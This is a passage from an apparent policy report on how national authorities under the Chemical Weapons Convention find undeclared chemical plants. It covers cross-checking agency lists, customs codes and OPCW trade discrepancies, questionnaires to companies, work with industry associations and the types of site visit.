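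The lists were hard to get. DHS asked all 50 states for theirs, and by 2015 only 14 had responded. Some of the others said the information was public and DHS could collect it itself, some refused to share, and some never answered. Persistence seems to have helped, since by June 2018 DHS was reviewing 43 lists from 34 states, according to *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)* (Anderson, 2019).

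By then DHS had made the comparisons routine, with written procedures. CISA reports that in the 2018 fiscal year DHS compared 16 datasets with its own filings and identified 439 possible non-filers. That is far fewer than the 3,300 of 2013, but it is unclear from the two figures whether fewer sites were missing or better matching had removed more false candidates. DHS planned to repeat the comparison with EPA's accident-prevention database every year, because that list overlapped most with its own. It also looked for data elsewhere, including at state offices for pesticides, fertilisers, the environment and occupational health.

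DHS also followed news and incident reports about chemical sites. By September 2018 it had found 115 facilities this way that warranted a closer look. Of these, 34 eventually filed, and 8 of those proved to be high-risk. That share is almost a quarter, compared with about 2 percent of the filers found through the EPA comparison. The numbers are small, and DHS had changed its method of rating risk in between, but an accident report at least describes a plant that was recently operating. A chemical weapons authority could add such reports to its sources with little effort.

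OSHA (2014), the US workplace safety agency, describes procedures under which DHS and EPA used each other's filings to look for sites that had reported to one agency but not the other. Identifying a site doesn't always bring it into compliance. E&E News reported that EPA identified between 13 and 15 potential violators of its own rules after the West explosion, and that at least two still did not comply three years later.

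GAO later examined the facilities covered by nine federal programmes and, as the trade publication HSToday reported, recommended that the agencies identify those subject to more than one. A permanent list of these overlaps would save each office from repeating the matching, provided someone keeps it up to date.

Comparing records can find few missing sites, as it did when the EPA Office of Inspector General used the Toxics Release Inventory to look for facilities missing from other EPA programmes. The office also warned that such analysis can take considerable resources. The number found probably depends on how many sites are missing and how similar the two sets of rules are. DHS and EPA both regulated sites for holding dangerous chemicals, so a site on one list had a fair chance of belonging on the other. No other set of rules matches the one for OCPFs that closely, and an authority that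 wrote to every site in a storage inventory would mostly reach users and traders. It would do better to start with permits that mention synthesis, even if those cover fewer sites and take longer to read.

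## Using customs and trade data to find undeclared activity

A national authority can also search customs records. A company that has never heard of the Convention still has to give its name and describe its goods when it brings a chemical across the border, so these records can include firms that no directory or trade association lists. The records are most useful for scheduled chemicals.

### What a commodity code identifies

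An importer describes its goods with a commodity code, which customs officers use to set duties and compile statistics. Almost all countries take the first six digits from the Harmonized System, a classification maintained by the World Customs Organization, and then add their own. The European Union adds two. Inorganic chemicals are mostly in chapter 28, organic chemicals in chapter 29 and miscellaneous mixtures in chapter 38.

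For years, few scheduled chemicals had their own customs code. Before 2017, thionyl chloride shared code 2812.10 with at least six other Schedule 3 chemicals, including phosgene and phosphorus trichloride, so a record of 50 tonnes under that code didn't show which of them had arrived. The 2017 edition of the Harmonized System gave new codes to the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals, including 2812.17 for thionyl chloride alone. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) calls the 33 new codes unique, but its table lists two Schedule 3 chemicals, ethyldiethanolamine and methyldiethanolamine, under the same one. Less traded chemicals still shared codes with larger groups. In the 2017 edition, methylphosphonic dichloride, a precursor of the nerve agent sarin, had the same code as at least five other scheduled chemicals.

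Across chemical trade controls, several chemicals often share one customs code. *Export Control Handbook for Chemicals* (Arnes Novau, Francescangeli and Sevini, 2025) lists about 2,100 chemicals that the EU controls for various reasons under only 408 codes, an average of about five chemicals per code.

An authority can't list every scheduled chemical with its code, because some entries in the schedules cover whole families of compounds. The OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022) contains 35,849 chemicals and is still not exhaustive. States declared only 2,236 between 1997 and the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the CWC. A search for previously declared chemicals would cover most of the trade but could miss an unusual member of a family.

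Codes also change between editions. One Schedule 2 flame retardant was under 2931.90 in the 2012 edition, 2931.36 in the 2017 edition and 2931.47 in the 2022 edition, which is now in force. An official who searches ten years of records needs all three codes, and will soon need to check for a fourth, because the World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables HS 2022* already link the current codes to a 2028 edition. Countries sometimes adopt a new edition late, so for a year or two the exporter and the importer may record the same shipment under different codes.

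The correct customs code for a chemical is sometimes uncertain. National customs administrations classify goods, and the World Customs Organization (WCO)'s *Materials for the classification of chemical products* warns that the WCO's committee has not officially decided the codes of some listed substances. In November 2000 the OPCW asked the WCO to confirm the codes in the OPCW's handbook of chemicals. The WCO's *Classification of Certain Chemical Products Relating to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) shows that the question was still on a committee's agenda eleven months later.

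Mixtures are harder to find than pure chemicals. A solution of a scheduled chemical may fall under a residual code in chapter 38 that also covers thousands of unrelated products, and the description may be just a trade name. Importers can also use the wrong code by mistake, or deliberately to pay less duty or hide the chemical. Customs officers can catch some of these cases by testing samples, if they have a laboratory that can recognise scheduled chemicals. The OPCW planned a November 2026 course for analytical chemists from laboratories that support customs services.

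Adding chemical registry numbers to customs records would let officials distinguish many of the chemicals that share a commodity code. Singapore does this with product codes that subdivide its commodity codes. Each product code in the National Environment Agency's *Chemicals Classified under HS Codes Controlled by PCD(HS)* (2023) corresponds to one registry number. Other authorities can ask customs to collect the registry number on the import form, or search the free-text description for it.

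Some shipments leave no usable customs record. Goods in a free port or free trade zone are physically in the country but may not have passed through ordinary import procedures, and the government may not know about them. Inside a customs union, a lorry can carry a chemical from one member state to another without a customs declaration, because the union's rules don't treat the journey as an import. The Convention's reporting rules are based on the physical movement of the chemical, so the state still has to count it. The authority depends on companies to report this trade.

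### What trade records can prove

A customs entry can show which company imported or exported a scheduled chemical, how much, when, and the country of origin or destination. If national law requires companies to report all such trade, and the customs code covers only one chemical, the authority can compare the names in the customs file with those in its declaration database. Any company that appears only in the customs file goes on the candidate list.

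Each chemical licence issued by Singapore Customs sets the maximum quantity of a chemical that the company may handle that year for each activity (Singapore Customs, 2025). An official could use permits to compare a licensed company's total imports for the year with that maximum. A company that imports 60 tonnes on a licence for 40 has broken the terms of the licence, and one that imports the same chemical without a licence may never have contacted the authority.

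Trade records may not show which factory uses an imported chemical, because the importer may be a trader that sells it to several plants. Britain partly addresses this through the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's reporting form, which has fields for the British companies that supplied a scheduled chemical and those that bought it. The department uses this information to find companies it doesn't know about. A trader must report its direct imports, but a factory that buys from the trader doesn't report the purchase as an import. If the factory only consumes a Schedule 3 chemical, it doesn't have to report that chemical, so the department would learn of the factory only from the trader's list of customers.

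Officials can sometimes infer that an undeclared plant exists when a country exports more of a chemical than it imported and declared producing. Suppose a country exported 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, imported 100 tonnes, and had declared plants that produced 250 tonnes. That leaves a gap of 150 tonnes, which is a minimum because domestic customers will also have used some of the supply. An undeclared producer could explain the gap, but traders may also have sold old stock, or someone may have misreported a figure. Customs records list the exporters, so officials can ask each of them who made the chemical.

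Chemicals that never cross a border don't appear in these records. A plant that makes a scheduled chemical has no imports or exports under the chemical's customs code if it converts the chemical into something else on the same site or sells it only to domestic customers. The gap is wider for OCPFs, because states don't report trade in unscheduled chemicals to the OPCW. Customs offices do record acetone exports, for example, but a large regular exporter might equally be a manufacturer, a trader or a company that recovers used solvent.

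### How the OPCW compares two states' figures

A country's customs records show only its side of a transaction. But each state also reports to the OPCW its yearly imports and exports of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, broken down by partner country. The OPCW's Secretariat compares State A's reported exports to State B with State B's reported imports from State A.

A transfer discrepancy occurs when the quantities two states report for the trade between them differ by more than the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, distinguishes two kinds. In the first, both states report the trade, but their figures differ by more than the threshold. In the second, one state reports a transfer above the threshold and the other reports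 nothing.

Discrepancies are very common. The table counts a transfer as one chemical traded between two member states in a year.

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share of those above the threshold | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

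The share had been 66 percent for 2017 and 69 percent for 2018, and the Stimson Center warned that it was rising steadily. Later figures from the OPCW (2024) and its report for the following year suggest that it has levelled off at about 70 percent. The trade is large, with states reporting transfers of about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals and about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals for 2023.

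When the Secretariat finds a discrepancy, it writes to the national authorities concerned. The letter refers to national totals, so it doesn't name a company. Each authority has to recheck the company reports behind its own total, and it can then look for customs entries from the partner country that don't match any of them. It should also search the last weeks of the previous year and the first weeks of the next. If that fails, it can ask the partner country's authority which exporters shipped the chemical and to whom, although confidentiality rules may limit the answer.

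How far an authority can take an investigation depends on its powers. The Stimson Center found that some authorities can require companies to help with an investigation, while others need another ministry's permission to start one. In some countries customs has no mandate to give the authority trade data, a problem common enough that the OPCW listed it as a preset answer in its 2017 survey.

The authority replies on a form by choosing a cause from a list and entering the quantity that the cause explains. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* separates causes that require the state to correct its declaration, such as a typing error, from those that do not, such as a shipment that arrived after New Year. An authority can also reply that it has checked its original figure and found it correct, which leaves the discrepancy unexplained.

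The list has no entry for a company that failed to report. The entry "lack of declaration" refers to a state that still has to submit its own yearly declaration. An authority that discovered an unknown importer would probably have to choose "other" and describe the case. A count of the replies by cause would therefore not show how many discrepancies had led authorities to a company that failed to declare.

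These comparisons are useful to investigators mainly because the figures come from two governments. A company can hide an import by giving its own customs office a false description, but it doesn't control what the foreign supplier tells its own government. The comparison fails if the supplier helps with the deception or if its government files nothing. For 2023, 124 states appeared in the reported trade in Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 states submitted a declaration that year. At least 22 states therefore appeared only because a trading partner had named them, though some may have traded too little to owe a report.

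### Why most discrepancies have innocent causes

Many of the discrepancies behind the 70 percent rate could have arisen without anyone hiding a consignment, because the causes that the OPCW describes as common are mostly mistakes or differences between national rules. The OPCW's annual totals don't divide the cases by cause, so the share that involves a non-declarer is unknown.

Many discrepancies in trade data are clerical. A company may report litres instead of kilograms, or an official may enter kilograms as tonnes. Some countries use the comma as a decimal mark, so one careful official can read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes and another can read it as one thousand five hundred.

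Timing causes other discrepancies. If 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical leave port on 28 December and arrive on 9 January, the exporting state counts them in the old year and the importing state in the new one. That one shipment can produce a discrepancy in each year. A mixture can produce even more. In an OPCW example, one state declares 58 tonnes of a flame retardant as a mixture with its own registry number, while the other declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The comparison produces three discrepancies even though the totals match.

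Officials can also confuse two chemicals. In another of the OPCW's examples, State A reports exporting 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine and State B reports importing 20, a discrepancy of 35 tonnes. State A then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were triethanolamine and corrects its figure to 35. This reduces the gap to 15 tonnes, below the OPCW's 30-tonne threshold for a discrepancy. The remaining 15 tonnes are still unexplained and may include trade by a company that didn't report.

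Transit causes another kind of error. If a chemical goes from State A to State C through a port in State B, the exporter may name State B as the destination. The records then show an export to State B that State B never recorded as an import, and an import by State C with no matching export. The OPCW expects states to name the final destination.

States also apply different rules to weak mixtures, because national law may set a lower concentration limit than the OPCW does. In the OPCW's example, a state with a 10 percent limit reports exporting 25.8 tonnes of methylphosphonic dichloride, while its partner, with the standard 30 percent limit, reports importing 21 tonnes. Both have followed the rules, but the 4.8-tonne gap is well above the 1-tonne threshold for that chemical.

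Official documents differ on the most common cause of discrepancies. The OPCW's guidance lists drafting errors among the most frequent, while its review of the discrepancies for 2015 found that the most common causes were differences in national rules and in how states collected data. Better software can help an authority reduce false alarms by catching errors such as a misplaced decimal point, but it can't remove discrepancies that arise because two states' laws set different thresholds.

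### How national thresholds hide importers

The Convention's threshold of 30 tonnes for trade in a Schedule 3 chemical applies to a country's total for the year, not to each company. To calculate that total, an authority needs reports from companies that each trade much less than 30 tonnes. Canada and Britain require importers and exporters to report any quantity, while Germany requires a report above 1 tonne.

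Many other countries require less of companies. The Stimson Center studied the laws of more than 30 states that trade significant quantities of these chemicals and found that most apply the Convention's thresholds for states to individual companies. Under such a rule, ten companies could each import 25 tonnes of a chemical without reporting it or breaking national law, and the country's declaration would be 250 tonnes short.

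A strict reporting rule can make a country look worse by creating discrepancies with its trading partners' figures. If Canada counts every small shipment and its partner counts only the large ones, their totals will differ. The number of discrepancies involving a state is therefore a poor measure of how careful its authority is.

### An example with thionyl chloride

Suppose State A reports that it exported 95 tonnes of thionyl chloride to State B, and State B reports that it imported 20. The gap of 75 tonnes is far above the 30-tonne threshold, so both authorities receive a letter. State B's officials then search customs records for code 2812.17. They find three importers, which brought in 20, 45 and 30 tonnes, and only the first had reported its imports.

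The quantities add up to 95 tonnes, which makes an error in State A's figure unlikely. State B's law determines what the other two companies must declare.

| National rule for Schedule 3 imports | Importers that must report | Total State B would declare | Gap with State A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any quantity, as in Canada and the United Kingdom | All three | 95 tonnes | None |
| More than 1 tonne, as in Germany | All three | 95 tonnes | None |
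| More than 30 tonnes for each company | Only the importer of 45 tonnes | 45 tonnes | 50 tonnes |

Under the British, Canadian or German rule, both companies are non-declarers and must file a trade report. Under the last rule, the importer of 45 tonnes must file one, but the importer of exactly 30 tonnes does not have to. State B would still have to correct its total to 95 tonnes and would have good reason to lower its national threshold.

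The officials should look for both companies, even if finding one would satisfy the OPCW. If they found only the importer of 45 tonnes, State B's corrected total would be 65 tonnes and the gap would fall to 30 tonnes. A gap counts as a discrepancy only if it is larger than 30 tonnes, so the Secretariat would close the case while the third importer was still unknown.

Neither company has to make a plant-site declaration just because it imported thionyl chloride, but the import is a reason to check how each company uses the chemical. Chemists use thionyl chloride to add chlorine to organic molecules, often as a step towards making a drug, pesticide or dye. A factory that buys it by the tonne may well be synthesising discrete organic chemicals, and so may be an undeclared OCPF.

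The authority can roughly estimate how much a factory could produce from the size of the purchase. Suppose the second importer sells all 45 tonnes of thionyl chloride to one factory, which uses it to turn benzoic acid into benzoyl chloride. Each molecule of thionyl chloride makes one molecule of product, which is about 18 percent heavier, so the factory could make at most about 53 tonnes. That is far below the 200-tonne threshold for ordinary organic chemicals, although the factory's other products might bring the site's total above it. If the factory instead makes 4-fluorobenzoyl chloride, the same 45 tonnes could yield up to 60 tonnes. Because this product contains fluorine, the threshold is 30 tonnes for the plant, so the factory would probably owe a declaration.

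The customer might also make lithium batteries, some of which contain thionyl chloride, and produce no organic chemicals. Officials can't tell from the customs record whether the chemical went to a battery maker or a chemical factory. They can get the importer's name from that record and the customer's name from the importer's sales records, but they then have to find out what the customer does with the chemical.

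### Whether a shared ledger would help

Authorities now discover discrepancies months after the trade, when companies may have trouble finding the paperwork. The Stimson Center began a project in September 2021 with Canada's foreign ministry to see whether buyers, sellers and authorities could share one record from the start. Its prototype, MATCH (Monitoring and Tracking Chemicals), uses a blockchain, which is a ledger that participants hold copies of and can add entries to but not delete them from.

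In MATCH, the exporting and importing companies both record a shipment. The software converts units, adjusts for concentration, compares the two entries and flags any difference to the companies and authorities responsible. It also adds up each country's yearly totals, which removes a step where officials make mistakes. Access rules keep a company's data from its competitors.

The developers tested the system on fictional states, using real trade data and national laws. According to the Stimson Center, industry representatives and officials who tried it praised its ease of use and automation. The Center's account includes no measured error rates and no comparison with an ordinary shared database, which could also convert units and match entries. The blockchain mainly adds a history that no single participant can rewrite. That could matter to governments that don't trust each other, but it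 doesn't ensure that the original entries are accurate.

A more basic limit on MATCH's ability to find non-declarers is that companies have to take part. An importer that doesn't know about the Convention wouldn't have an account. If its foreign supplier recorded the sale, the system might still expose the importer within days instead of a year later, because the supplier's entry would have no matching entry from the importer. The Stimson Center suggests adding customs officers and transport firms, which the prototype doesn't include. Customs records would be the more valuable addition, because an importer without an account still has to bring its goods through customs.

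## Contacting companies and working through industry associations

A factory's manager knows what it makes, which permits and customs files can only suggest. Once a national authority has a list of candidate companies, the cheapest way to check most of them is to write to them and ask. The authority should interpret the answers carefully, because a manager who has never heard of the Convention may honestly but wrongly reply that it doesn't apply.

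### From general publicity to a referral

An authority can begin with steps that cost little per company and save the expensive ones for companies that don't respond.

General publicity is the cheapest way to reach companies. In December 2024 India's national authority, NACWC, issued a circular on who had to declare for that year. Mondaq, a website that carries lawyers' articles, relayed its contents in *Ensuring Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*. NACWC can't tell who has read a circular, and most people who look out for one already know about the Convention. Publicity may still reach a company that isn't on anyone's list, and it weakens the excuse that the government never told anyone.

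The authority then sends each candidate a letter with a short screening questionnaire and a deadline for the reply. A manager is less likely to throw the letter away if it names the site and explains why the authority chose that site, for example because its environmental permit describes organic synthesis. The letter should leave out the tonnage in the permit, so that the company's own figure remains an independent check.

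Letters can go astray when staff leave, so an authority writing to a company for the first time can address one letter to the plant manager and another to the registered office. Britain's online declaration system also uses two contacts. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's guide to the system, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), each site has a main contact and a legal contact, who is usually the company secretary or someone similar. Both receive advance notice of the declaration and its deadline.

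If a company does not reply, officials send a reminder or, better, telephone and ask who deals with chemical regulations. After that they can serve a legal notice, which takes longer to prepare because it must name the right legal entity and officials must be able to prove delivery. In Britain, a company that knowingly gives false information in response to a notice commits an offence, which might not be the case if it gave the same answer to an ordinary letter. The last step is to refer the company to staff who can check its records or visit.

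In this invented example, an authority writes to 400 companies. 180 reply, 200 do not, and 20 letters come back undelivered. A telephone reminder brings 90 more replies and a legal notice brings another 95, so 15 of the 200 still have not replied. Officials refer those 15, along with 40 companies whose answers conflict with other records.

| Step | Companies | Staff time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
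| Letter and questionnaire | 400 | 15 minutes | 100 |
| Telephone reminder | 200 | 15 minutes | 50 |
| Legal notice | 110 | 1 hour | 110 |
| Reading the replies | 365 | 20 minutes | 122 |
| Referral for checking | 55 | 8 hours | 440 |

The total is 822 hours, about half a year's work for one person, and more than half of those hours are for the 55 referrals. Serving notices on all 400 companies at the start would take 400 hours, compared with 260 for the first three steps here, but it would save several weeks. An authority that starts late might reasonably choose the notices, since the OPCW expects the declaration within 90 days of the end of the year. The Indian Chemical Council, the industry's national association, avoids some of the time pressure by holding its awareness events between November and January.

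The time recipients spend answering also matters. A firm with two products can probably answer in half an hour, but one with fifty may need a chemist to spend a day on it.

Published British figures mostly cover companies that the authority already knows. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero contacts roughly 350 organisations each year. Its 2025 counts for each type of declaration add up to 329, although one organisation can appear under more than one type. Most of the organisations it contacts are therefore probably existing filers or licence holders. Its annual report has no separate figure for companies it approached for the first time.

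### Silence, "not applicable" and returned mail

Officials can infer very little when a company doesn't answer an ordinary letter, because the letter may have been misplaced or mistaken for an advertisement. Ignoring a properly delivered legal notice is more serious and may itself be an offence. Officials should follow up with silent companies according to the strength of their other evidence, so a company with a permit to synthesise 900 tonnes a year comes before one that appears only in an old directory.

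A plant may still be running even if mail to the company is returned, because the company may have moved its office, changed its name or sold the factory. Officials should check the business register and write to the plant's own address. They should keep the site on the list until somebody, such as the local safety inspector, confirms that production has stopped.

The most common answer will probably be "not applicable", which is nearly useless on its own. The authority needs to know what the company makes, how, and how much it made last year. An official can compare an answer such as "not applicable, we blend purchased solvents" with the company's permit, and should telephone the company if the permit describes a reactor.

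Officials should also check a random sample of the "no" replies that look convincing. If 3 of 30 turn out to be wrong, the other convincing replies probably include more from companies that should have declared, and one of the authority's questions may be unclear.

### What to ask

The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook that companies can use to assess themselves, opens with three questions. They cover whether a company is involved with scheduled or unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, whether it carries out an activity that counts, and whether the quantity and concentration exceed the thresholds. The handbook then sets out five steps for classifying each chemical:

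1. List every chemical on the site with its name, registry number and formula.
2. Compare the registry numbers with those of individually listed chemicals.
3. Check for phosphorus, sulphur, fluorine, arsenic or nitrogen.
4. If any of these is present, compare the chemical with the families in the schedules.
5. If it belongs to none of them, test it against the definition of a discrete organic chemical.

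This procedure is sound for a chemist whose employer already knows about the Convention, but it is too much for a first letter to a soap maker, who would have to learn the treaty's terms before answering anything. India's form for sites declaring unscheduled chemicals for the first time has a better order. According to NACWC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company enters its three major products before it sorts any chemicals into the treaty's categories.

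A screening questionnaire can go further in this direction and leave the classification to the authority. The following draft would fit on two pages.

| Question for the company | Use to the authority |
|---|---|
| What does this site make, including anything it makes only for its own use? | Brings in products that the company never sells |
| Which products or intermediates do you make by a chemical reaction, and which do you only blend, dilute, purify or repackage? | Separates synthesis from other work |
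| How many tonnes of each did you make last year, not counting water or other ingredients? An estimate will do. | Lets officials add up the total themselves |
| Which building or production unit made each one, and did it go to another unit for further reaction? | Shows which intermediates count |
| Do any of them contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine? | Identifies products with the 30-tonne threshold |
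| Did you make, use, process, destroy, import or export any chemical on the attached list? How much? | Covers scheduled chemicals, listed by trade name and registry number |
| Do you expect any of these answers to change next year? | Sets the date for another letter |
| Who owns and operates the site, what other sites do they have, and has the company changed its name? | Links the reply to other records |
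| Which trade associations do you belong to? | Shows whom the associations fail to reach |
| Who answered these questions, and what is their job? | Gives officials somebody to telephone |

The form should have no "not applicable" box at the top, because a busy manager would tick it and stop. The attached list needs to be short, since a list of every known scheduled chemical would fill a book. It could contain the scheduled chemicals that companies trade most often, with a separate question about unusual phosphorus compounds.

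Companies can take most of the figures from existing records. The 2006 handbook suggests using batch records, flow-meter readings, inventory logs and shipping documents. Even declared sites don't always keep these in order. The UK government's *Annual Report on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2007) describes a Schedule 2 site whose records could not show conclusively what had happened to its chemicals, although nobody suspected a diversion to weapons. In response, the government reminded companies of their duties. A first questionnaire should therefore accept estimates and leave exact figures for the declaration.

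### Why an honest manager may answer no

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero warns companies in its guidance that the Convention uses some terms differently from everyday chemistry. Sodium thiocyanate, like potassium cyanide, counts as a discrete organic chemical, and the lower threshold applies to it because it contains sulphur. A plant that made 40 tonnes of it last year must declare, even if its manager doesn't think of the company as making organic chemicals.

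Managers also tend to think about what they sell, and may forget a declarable intermediate that never leaves the site.

Official advice can also cause mistakes. NACWC's FAQ lists hydrocarbons and explosives as exempt chemicals without explaining that the exemption applies to whole sites. In its instructions for the first-time form, NACWC tells companies to list each discrete organic chemical they make more than 200 tonnes of. A site that makes 90 tonnes each of three such chemicals would list none of them, although its total of 270 tonnes is declarable. The form has a later field for the total, but a manager with nothing to list may stop before reaching it. The 2006 handbook treats intermediates used to make another unscheduled chemical as not reportable, which overlooks those that pass between plants.

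The wrong person may also fill in the form. The handbook recommends somebody who knows basic chemistry, or can ask a colleague who does, and suggests talking to the people who run the process. A letter to the head office may instead reach an accountant who doesn't know which chemical reactions the company uses.

For companies already in the British system, the department fills in the answers to its screening questions before sending the form, and the company can amend them. This saves time, but a manager could easily confirm last year's answers without noticing that a new production line has made them wrong. It may be worth leaving the answers on products and tonnage blank every few years.

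### What an industry association can add

India works extensively through an industry association. NACWC arranged for the Indian Chemical Council to run help desks, and the council's *ICC CWC Helpdesks* lists them in Vadodara, Mumbai, New Delhi and Hyderabad. The desks have held awareness events since 2008 and help companies file without errors. NACWC's website links to their contact details.

A company may find it easier to ask an association an awkward question than to ask the office that could prosecute it. Associations can also bring in speakers whom managers trust. At events in January 2019, staff from factories that had hosted an OPCW inspection described what had happened, and an adviser who had led OPCW inspection teams explained the procedure. The organisers assured the audience that inspections did not disrupt production. Such reassurance could matter to a company that knows it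 has a duty to declare but fears what will follow.

Associations can also help outsiders get access to plants, since few owners would let strangers stay for weeks at the request of an office they had never dealt with. In 2018 the OPCW placed trainees at 18 chemical plant sites in 14 countries for three weeks, with help from the International Council of Chemical Associations and national associations.

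It is less clear how many non-declarers an association finds. The Indian Chemical Council's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports on four events in Maharashtra within eleven days that January, which about 140 people attended. At Roha, 35 of the 39 participants came from facilities that already declared, and at Taloja all 25 did. The Tarapur event was explicitly meant to identify companies unaware of their duty to declare, yet most of its participants, who numbered about 49, also came from declaring facilities.

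These events may well have improved the declarations, and some of the questions at Roha came from new declarants. But a talk on the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly attracts people who already know why they should go. The Council doesn't report how many participants later filed for the first time. The help desks also run a programme to identify potential declarants and traders, but its results haven't been published either. In 2024 the Council won an OPCW award, and its director general thanked the help desk staff, according to Chemical Market's *Indian Chemical Council Wins 2024 OPCW-The Hague Award*. The award recognises their work but is little help in estimating how many companies still fail to declare.

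The Council made a promising choice in holding these events in the halls of local manufacturers' associations, which probably include firms that would never join a chemical body. Two deputy directors from the regional industrial safety office attended the Tarapur event. Officials like them visit factories of every kind and could tell the organisers whom to invite next time.

### Whom the associations miss

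Small firms may not want to pay an association's subscription, and traders have no factory for a chemical association to visit. Even a helpful association may have too few staff. The Indian Chemical Council's *Regional CWC Helpdesks* assigns the New Delhi desk an area running from Jammu and Kashmir to Odisha and the north-east.

Some companies use chemicals without thinking of themselves as part of the chemical industry. The OPCW's *Collaboration Between National Authorities and Chemical Industry* (2019) describes a 2018 meeting in Doha where officials and industry representatives discussed these companies and proposed a national inventory of small and medium-sized firms, grouped by sector. Textile, leather, furniture and construction firms may use flame retardants listed in Schedule 2, and makers of personal care and construction products may use additives listed in Schedule 3. Participants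 also wanted authorities to involve traders, transport companies and storage firms.

Grouping companies by sector works better for Schedule 2 chemicals. A textile firm that blends more than a tonne of a listed flame retardant into a coating may have to declare its plant site, because blending counts as processing. But a cosmetics firm that buys a Schedule 3 additive from a domestic supplier and uses it up doesn't have to declare anything. An authority with little time should therefore approach the textile and furniture federations first, and ask the cosmetics federation mainly about imports and exports.

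Suppliers can reach some of the companies that associations miss. The 2006 handbook recommends that anyone selling a scheduled chemical add a statement to the invoice or shipping documents. With its model wording for Schedule 2, the seller tells customers that they may have to report if they process, consume, import or export the chemical. The wording for Schedule 3 mentions exports. The extra line of text costs the seller almost nothing, and the warning goes to every customer, including those that don't belong to an association.

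An accounts clerk may be the only person who reads the statement. If the authority has the suppliers' customer lists, it can write to the customers itself. British companies enter these lists in their declarations, and a list can contain a hundred names or more. Neither method helps much in finding OCPFs, because the handbook has no model statement for unscheduled chemicals, and a company's purchases of ordinary raw materials don't reveal whether its output will pass 200 tonnes.

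Some countries have no strong industry association to work with. The OPCW thinks national associations are likely to be better established where the chemical industry is large. In January 2025 it was still giving individual help to states that had difficulty identifying declarable activities. An authority in that position may have to start with chambers of commerce and the managers of industrial estates.

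### The association's interest in sparing its members

The participants at Doha called for more effort to find sites with declarable activities. They also wanted any move to risk-based inspections to avoid increasing the number of declarable sites or burdening industry further. These positions are compatible, because finding a site that should already have been declared doesn't change the rules. But associations depend on their members' subscriptions, and members dislike paperwork. An association that holds both views may therefore put more effort into opposing new requirements than into finding sites that haven't met existing ones.

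An association's members can also gain from a fuller register. Some participants complained that inspectors returned too often to the same sites. If the OPCW carries out a fixed number of inspections, each newly declared plant makes a visit to any other plant slightly less likely. A company that has borne the cost of declaring for years may resent a competitor that hasn't. So an association is likely to be keener to find non-members that haven't declared than to expose one of its own members.

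An authority should leave publicity and technical help to the association but keep the candidate list, the legal notices and the decisions about who is exempt. This is consistent with India's rules, under which NACWC holds the declarant solely responsible for the completeness and accuracy of its declaration, so a company can't blame a help desk for mistakes. The authority also should not ask help desk staff to report companies, because companies would soon stop asking them questions. Staff could instead tell a company plainly that it has to file, and by when.

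The Doha participants suggested that associations reward good practice with publicity, study visits or money. Rewards might encourage members to appoint somebody to handle declarations, but they won't reach a company that has never heard of the association.

### Ignorance or evasion

Outreach works only on companies that would file if they understood the rule, so its value depends on how many non-declarers would do so. The best numbers on this come from letters the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent in 2013 to facilities that seemed to have missed its chemical security rule.

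One letter was enough for most of the facilities that owed a report, which fits ignorance or carelessness better than a determined effort to hide. In total, 1,123 facilities filed or promised to, while 422 denied having to file or never answered. Even if all 422 were hiding something, the first group would be more than twice as large, and many of the denials were presumably correct.

The figures don't settle the matter, because a letter both informs a company of its duty and reveals that the government has noticed the company. A manager who had known about the rule for years and hoped to escape it might also file after receiving one. DHS didn't set up the mailing as an experiment, so there is no way to separate the two effects.

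The sample was also skewed towards companies with nothing to hide. DHS had found these facilities in Environmental Protection Agency records, so most had presumably already told the government about their chemicals. A company that hid its activities from every agency would not have received a letter. The result therefore applies fairly well to an acetone maker with an environmental permit, but hardly at all to a plant making something forbidden.

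A letter that mentions chemical weapons could also alarm a manager into either answering quickly or calling a lawyer and saying as little as possible.

A national authority could use its own mailings to get better evidence of why companies fail to declare. It could send half the candidate companies, chosen at random, a letter that only explains the duty to declare, and send the other half the same letter with a paragraph on penalties. If both halves filed at about the same rate, a lack of fear of punishment was probably not why they had failed to file. Officials could also ask every late filer when it first heard of the Convention. Some would lie, but a company that joined an industry association's mailing list five years ago would find it hard to claim that it had heard only recently.

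## Visiting suspected plants and bringing them into the system

Letters and telephone calls settle most cases, but a few companies give answers that conflict with their permits, or never reply. Somebody then has to visit the plant. Only some types of visit can go ahead without the owner's agreement.

### Who may visit an undeclared plant

| Visit | Who decides on it | Notice to the company | Can it reach an undeclared site? |
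|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory visit | National authority and the company together | By appointment | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Compulsory national inspection | National authority, usually with a magistrate's warrant | Possibly none | Yes, if national law allows it |
| Routine OPCW inspection | OPCW | 120 hours for an OCPF | No |
| Challenge inspection | Another member state, which asks the OPCW | 12 hours | Yes |

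Advisory visits are the easiest to arrange. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UK National Authority (UKNA), describes preliminary visits to newly declared Schedule 2 sites and to Schedule 3 sites above the inspection threshold of 200 tonnes. Officials explain the declaration, the inspection that may follow and the company's legal duties. An OCPF (other chemical production facility) can ask for the same help once the OPCW has announced an inspection.

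Officials make these visits to companies that have already filed. An authority could also offer one to a company on its candidate list, and an owner who honestly believes the plant is exempt may welcome free advice. But the owner can decline, and officials see only what the owner chooses to show them.

### Australia's powers of entry

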